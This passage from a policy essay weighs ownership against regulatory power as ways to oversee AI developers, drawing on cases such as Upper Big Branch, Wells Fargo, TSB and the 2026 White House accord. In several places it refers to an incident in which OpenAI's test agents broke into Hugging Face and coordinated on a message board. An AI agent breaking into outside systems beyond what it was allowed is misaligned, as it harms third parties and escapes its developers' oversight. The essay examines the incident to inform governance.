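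So a board can make lying very expensive if the contract and the evidence allow it. But McDonald's already had the evidence on its own servers when it dismissed Easterbrook, and it was the tip, not the dismissal, that led the board to it.

The two powers are interchangeable in one respect. For a given job, the penalty needed to make a manager admit a problem depends only on the ratio of q, the chance of dismissal after an admission, to p, the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, halving q cuts the required penalty from $40 million to $15 million, as does doubling p. An owner who can credibly promise this leniency therefore encourages candour as much as a regulator who doubles the number of examinations.

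The formula leaves out a difference between the two changes. Leniency can only get managers to reveal what they already know, whereas an examiner may also find what they have missed, such as the meaning of the agents' message board.

An owner can send in its own examiners instead of relying on the people under suspicion, as OpenAI's foundation could under its right of access to the company. Of all the owner's options, this comes closest to replacing a regulator, because it imitates what a regulator does. But the foundation's examiners could not make an unwilling former employee answer questions, obtain Hugging Face's records or compare OpenAI with its rivals.

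The argument for the owner also depends on the owner and management being different people. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds about 60% of its votes. Elon Musk runs and controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. At these companies, the power to remove managers belongs to the executive it is supposed to discipline, so it cannot replace the power to compel information.

### When the regulator knows and the company carries on

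Regulators can fail in the opposite way. In 2009, federal inspectors issued 515 citations and orders at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, 48 of which required miners to leave parts of the mine. Its owner, Massey Energy, contested many of the penalties, fixed enough to reopen those parts and kept producing coal. Guards warned the miners by radio when inspectors arrived, and the company recorded some hazards in its production books but left them out of the safety books that inspectors read. On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 men.

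The inspectors had been deceived about some hazards, but they knew that the mine was dangerous. They could not change the company's determination to put coal first. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had told mine superintendents in a 2005 memo to ignore requests to do anything except produce coal. Massey's shareholders could have changed that, yet six weeks after the explosion they re-elected all three directors who were up for election. In December 2015, more than five years after the miners died, a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break safety rules, and he served a year in prison.

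An AI regulator would also be limited by its jurisdiction. Even if the FTC had received OpenAI's alert of 27 June, it could not have ordered the company to stop testing a model that nobody could buy without first persuading a court that the test made OpenAI's promises to customers deceptive. That would have taken far longer than two weeks.

Legislators can fix much of this by giving a regulator some of the powers an owner has. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, from growing until it improved its controls. The limit lasted more than seven years, until June 2025. It shows that a regulator can make a company's directors care about something other than growth, though slowly. Wills would let supervisors of AI companies delay a release, and also expects them to be more lenient with companies that volunteer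 information, so that companies would lose less by admitting a fault.

The two powers are therefore not equally good substitutes for each other. A law can let a regulator stop a project or remove an executive, but an owner cannot give itself the power to question strangers under oath. Even so, a regulator that can forbid a company to run a dangerous test is poorly placed to decide which products the company should build instead, or whom to hire to make them safe.

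### A state that profits from the companies it polices

If the government owned the developers, it could in principle use both kinds of power. However, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, recommends clearly separating the state's role as owner from its other roles, particularly market regulation, in its 2024 *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*. The guidelines are not binding, and this recommendation is mainly meant to address the risk that a state might favour its own companies over private competitors. The same reasoning applies to safety, because an official responsible for the value of the shares has a reason not to publicize a fault.

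The United States has twice moved to separate safety regulation from work that conflicted with it. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and Congress split it up because critics thought promotion was taking priority over regulation. The Minerals Management Service collected about $13 billion a year for the government from oil, gas and mining while also regulating safety on offshore rigs. A month after the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, the interior secretary announced that he would divide the agency so that rig inspectors would no longer work for the people who collected the money.

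Public stakes in AI companies would recreate the same conflict on a larger scale. Senator Bernie Sanders expects his fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If an official exposed a fault and the shares fell by 5%, the fund would lose $350 billion, as much as it pays out in a year, and each person's payment would eventually fall by about $50. Voters might well accept smaller payments for the sake of safety, but politicians would notice the drop.

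The smaller stakes under discussion would probably be worse for safety than no stake at all. A 5% holding in OpenAI would be worth tens of billions of dollars but would not be enough to elect a director. It would give the government a financial reason to be lenient without giving it any power over management or any right to information.

A government can also hold power over a company without sharing in its profits. Under the deal that let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI company could include a right to incident records and a veto over large training runs. This would avoid the financial conflict but not the political one, since a president could use the veto to settle a quarrel.

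Separate agencies reduce the conflict only if the regulator can resist the president. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency's chairman now helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### Who wants ownership, and what for

Sanders is the only prominent figure in Washington's debate who wants ownership mainly for control. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that a seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares to block harmful decisions. The government would get half the board seats, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Its directors could then block any proposal that came to the board, but they could not dismiss a chief executive without a vote from one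 of the other directors. They also could not block something that never came to the board, such as a test that on-call staff had allowed to continue.

TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing. It also notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, holds no more than 10% of any public company. The fund invests to spread its risks and was never meant to run the companies it holds shares in.

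Sam Altman and Trump have talked mostly about money, such as Altman's idea for a fund that pays dividends to households. TAG24 reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to put any shares into investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Neither plan, as reported, has much to do with finding out whether a model is safe.

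Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, thinks the developers will end up in state hands because of their legal liabilities. TechRadar's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp reckons OpenAI will never IPO* reports that he told CNBC on 17 September that only the government could absorb those liabilities. TechRadar points out that Palantir would benefit commercially if businesses relied less on the big developers' models. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei have asked for more oversight but not for nationalization.

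Anthropic's stock market listing in November counts against Karp's prediction that public investors could not bear the risk. If the nationalization he proposes shielded developers from lawsuits, outsiders would lose one of their few ways to obtain the developers' records. Lawsuits exposed General Motors' secret change to its ignition switch and the error log of the Post Office's computer system.

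Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, opposes both government ownership and new regulation. Asked on 16 September whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he said "I hope not", according to BOL News. He would rather enforce existing laws when products cause harm, and he doubted that any regulation would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face. He is probably right that a ban on hacking would not have stopped it, since hacking was already illegal. But an examiner with the authority to stop the tests could have done so after reading the message board in June. Michael's approach would start only after the harm, and in this case the public already knew by then that something had gone wrong.

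Wills and other advocates of supervision want officials to have the information and the power to act on it without owning shares. Michael's strongest reply is that government would still "get in the middle" of running the companies. That fairly describes bank supervision, and the disagreement is over whether frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify the same involvement.

### Designs that combine the two

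Several governments have given an owner some legal power to obtain information, or given a regulator some power over people.

New Zealand's State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986 gives the ministers who hold a company's shares the right to request almost any information about its affairs after consulting the board, except details that would identify an employee or a customer. The US government got no comparable right with its Intel shares. But the Act gives ministers no inspectors, so they depend on the board for answers, and their main remedy for a bad answer is to replace the directors. Ministers had this right to information when Solid Energy, the state's coal company, got into serious trouble in 2013 with debts of NZ$389 million. The company had wrongly expected coal prices to stay high, and the ministers' right to ask for its forecasts did not correct that error.

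The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned electricity company, has had an inspector general since 1985. The inspector general works inside the organization but reports to both Congress and the board, can read any of its records, and can subpoena documents from outsiders. In December 2008, a dike failed at the authority's Kingston power plant and released more than a billion gallons of wet coal ash. Management commissioned a study of the cause. In July 2009, the inspector general reported that management had kept the study narrow with lawsuits in mind and had earlier received warnings that might have allowed it to prevent the spill.

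An owner who relied on management's study would have learned why the dike gave way but not that people had been warned. But the inspector general was already in place before the spill and did not prevent it. An inspector who answers to the owner can also be removed, and so is only as independent as the owner allows. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

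American bank regulators can remove an executive whom the owners want to keep. They have to show misconduct, such as an unsafe practice, that harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the executive. They also have to show that he was dishonest or persistently disregarded the bank's safety. He can have a hearing and appeal to a court. Removal usually comes with a ban from the whole industry, which makes it a much heavier threat than dismissal. Suppose a ban would cost the manager with the $10 million job another $20 million in future earnings, and that he risks it only if he hides a problem. With a 10% chance of discovery, hiding the problem costs him $3 million on average. He would admit it once the chance of discovery reached one in six, compared with one in two if he faced only dismissal.

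The power to compel information works slowly. Journalists reported the pressure on Wells Fargo's staff in 2013, regulators fined the bank in 2016, and its former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020. One regulator's own review found that it had known in 2010 of 700 complaints about sales practices. But obstructing a bank examination is a crime, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, later pleaded guilty to it for keeping damaging figures out of a document for examiners. An executive who withheld the same figures from shareholders' representatives would not have committed that offence.

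Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes it harder for executives to benefit from not knowing. Regulators must approve each senior manager's appointment, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without proving that the manager lied. Senior managers must also tell regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear, even if nobody asks.

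In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for relying too readily on the supplier's assurances instead of making sure it was ready. That is about a quarter of 1% of the $40 million penalty in the earlier example, so a fine that size would hardly change a manager's calculations. The duty behind the fine is more promising. If a named OpenAI executive had been answerable for the security of test environments, they would have had a reason to ask in June what the agents were doing in the package store, because ignorance would not have protected them.

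The regime is the best answer to the problem of managers who don't know the bad news. But "reasonable steps" means little until an industry has agreed what careful people do, and AI developers have barely begun to do that. So a law might punish a manager for missing something that few of his peers would have caught.

### The White House accord

The US government chose none of these designs in September 2026. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it describes four layers of control:

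- controls on models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and models that break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The signed accord carries no penalty for companies that fall short, although House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for them, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). The accord also names no agency to supervise it, does not say who may be an auditor, and does not require anyone to publish the audit results.

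In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies examines the accord's wording. The committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says its signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and uses "will" only for a promise to meet regularly. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight.

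The accord relies on directors to act if the right reports reach them. This is worth trying, since an auditor who reports to a committee can tell directors what the chief executive has left out. Toner and her colleagues on OpenAI's old board had no such source in 2023. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company already had a board safety committee and an internal group that assessed models, so the auditor is the part of the accord that would add most. But each company will choose and presumably pay its auditor. Gujarat's auditors worked under the same arrangement and passed factories that were breaking the law. And at Meta and SpaceX, the directors on the committee will owe their seats to the executive they oversee.

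According to Duball, Trump gave reporters this reason for leaving the matter to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That is a real difficulty, but directors face it as much as officials do, since few members of a board committee could read an agent's transcript either.

The accord may yet acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone suing a developer could then argue that a careful company would have adopted at least the four layers. A company that advertises its compliance while neglecting its audits might also be deceiving customers, which would give the FTC a clear reason to demand the records. The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring's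 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contains many of the accord's ideas. The firm also warns that joint work on standards may raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued the developers for allegedly coordinating a slowdown.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signers agreed some dates with the administration on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then too. With little effort, the committees could make this a better bet by choosing the auditors themselves, meeting them without management in the room, and publishing what each auditor asked to see and what the company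 refused.
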